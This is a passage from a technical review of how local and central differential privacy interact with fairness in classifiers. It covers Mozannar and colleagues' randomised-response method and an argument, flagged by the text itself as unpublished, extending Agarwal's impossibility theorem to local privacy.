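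Mozannar and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the true groups' rates from the reported ones before choosing the overrides. In the example, the lender would have to refuse about 60% of the people who reported A and whom it would otherwise approve, and the approval rate would be 33.5% in both true groups. If the lender knew everyone's true group, it could refuse a third of the members of A it would otherwise approve, and the approval rate would be 40% in both groups.

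Their full method has two steps. It trains a model on half the data to be approximately fair for the reported groups, then uses the other half to choose the overrides. For a two-group problem, the guaranteed limit on the final equalized odds gap is proportional to

C² / √n, where C = e^ε / (e^ε − 1)

and n is the number of records. C is 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. The guarantee holds with high probability and is very cautious. If the two groups and two outcomes are evenly spread, a guaranteed gap of at most 5 points with 95% probability requires about 590 million records at ε = 1, and about 2,000 times as many at ε = 0.1. The sampling errors calculated earlier suggest that far fewer would do in practice.

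On the Adult data, the two-step method had a smaller equalized odds gap than the first step alone at every ε, but it was less accurate. Under strong privacy the first step achieved little, because the reported groups already looked almost equal, so the fairness constraint had no effect.

The method suggests a similar treatment for data in which only some people disclose their group. This works if their willingness to disclose it depends only on their group and their outcome. Randomised response then has much the same effect as having fewer people disclose their group.

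Mozannar and colleagues also compared their first step with a centrally private version of the same training procedure. In the central version, the bounds on error and unfairness both get worse as ε falls. In the local version, the error bound does not depend on ε, because the features and labels contain no noise, but the unfairness bound depends on ε much more strongly than in the central version.

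### Why the two sets of studies disagree

The main differences are these.

| | Central studies | Local studies |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | Into counts, or into gradients computed from whole records | Usually into group membership and a few other attributes |
| Labels and other features | The model learns from them only through noisy gradients | The model learns from them exactly |
| Usual measure | Accuracy or loss that each group loses | Gaps in positive decisions or true positive rates |
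| Usual models | Neural networks, often on images | Decision trees or logistic regression on tables |
| Groups | Sometimes very rare, such as 500 images among 54,649 | Mostly two groups with many members each |

The results depend more on which column gets the noise than on who adds it. The label-flipping algorithm by Sanyal and colleagues is randomised response applied to labels, so people could flip their own labels before sending them, and the errors on rare subpopulations would be the same as if a curator had flipped them. Those errors arise because noise in the labels destroys the only evidence about a rare subpopulation, which noise in the group column would leave intact.

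The same ε also gives much weaker privacy in most of the local studies, which leave some of each person's data unprotected. If a lender randomises only people's sex and keeps their exact occupation, working hours and marital status, anyone with the data can still guess many people's sex. A model trained on such data can also memorise one person's unusual features and labels, which the guarantee does not cover. Much of the accuracy these studies preserve therefore comes from the unprotected data.

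If people randomised their whole records, group privacy would imply the same minimum error on rare subpopulations as it does with a curator. The actual error would usually be higher, because every feature of every record would contain its own noise.

The local studies that measured accuracy by group also found widening gaps, on the Texas insurance data and in some of the tests by Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues. The local and central results therefore differ mostly on approval rates and true positive rates. In both settings, these rates can become more equal across groups because a model with less information about people treats them more alike.

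### Whether the impossibility result carries over

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh write that central differential privacy may be fundamentally incompatible with fairness, but that for local privacy "no analogous incompatibility result is known". But if people randomise their whole records, such a result follows immediately from Agarwal's theorem that a purely private algorithm that guarantees fairness on every population can output only constant classifiers.

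Replacing one person's true record with another changes the probability of any set of reports by a factor of at most e^ε, because nobody else's report depends on that record. The learner uses only the reports, so the probability of any classifier changes by at most the same factor. The whole procedure therefore satisfies pure differential privacy in the central sense, and the theorem applies to it.

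The objection by Sanyal and colleagues that practitioners rarely use pure differential privacy has less force here, because randomised response satisfies the pure version.

Most local studies randomise only the group column, a case the theorem does not directly cover. But Agarwal's chain of neighbouring datasets can be adapted to demographic parity for classifiers that ignore the group. The following argument is a deduction from the original proof and does not come from a published paper.

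1. Fix everyone's features and labels, and suppose the learner might output a certain classifier. Change one person's true group. The probability of that classifier falls by a factor of at most e^ε, so it stays above zero. Changing one person after another leads from any assignment of people to groups to any other, so the learner might output the same classifier whatever people's true groups are.
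2. Suppose the classifier approves some people in the data and refuses others. One possible assignment puts everyone it approves in group A and everyone it refuses in group B. The approval rates are then 100% and 0%.

A learner that guarantees demographic parity on its training records must give everyone in those records the same answer, even if the allowed gap between groups is 99 percentage points.

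For example, a lender has four applicants, two earning $30,000 and two earning $50,000, and is considering an approval threshold of $40,000. If each income level has one member of each group, the threshold approves half of each group. At ε = 1, all four people report their true group with probability 0.731⁴, or 29%. If instead both high earners belong to A and both low earners to B, the lender receives those same reports with probability 0.731² × 0.269², or 3.9%, and cannot tell the two cases apart. Using the threshold in the second case approves everyone in A and nobody in B. A lender who knew the true groups could use the threshold only in the first case.

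The conclusion is weaker for the other fairness rules because the labels stay fixed along the chain. When the same construction sorts people into groups by how the classifier treats them, it leaves more than one possibility open.

| Guaranteed rule | Classifiers that remain possible on the training records |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Those that give everyone the same answer |
| Equal opportunity | Those that give all repayers the same answer |
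| Equalized odds | Those that give all repayers the same answer and all defaulters the same answer |
| Accuracy parity | Those that are right about everyone or wrong about everyone |

A perfect classifier satisfies the last three rules no matter how people are assigned to groups, so a learner with exact features and labels can output a perfect classifier if one exists. When people randomise their whole records, the chain of datasets can change the labels as well as the groups, and a classifier that is perfect on one dataset is then unfair on another.

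A trusted curator who protects only group membership with pure differential privacy faces the same limit, because neither step of the argument depends on who adds the noise.

The deduction's main weakness, like the original theorem's, is that it applies only to guarantees that must always hold. With 10,000 people, 5,000 of whom would have to change groups, the chain shows only that, at ε = 1, the probability of an unfair classifier is at least e^(−5,000) times its original value. Mozannar and colleagues can obtain useful classifiers from the same randomised reports because they allow their guarantee to fail with a small chosen probability.
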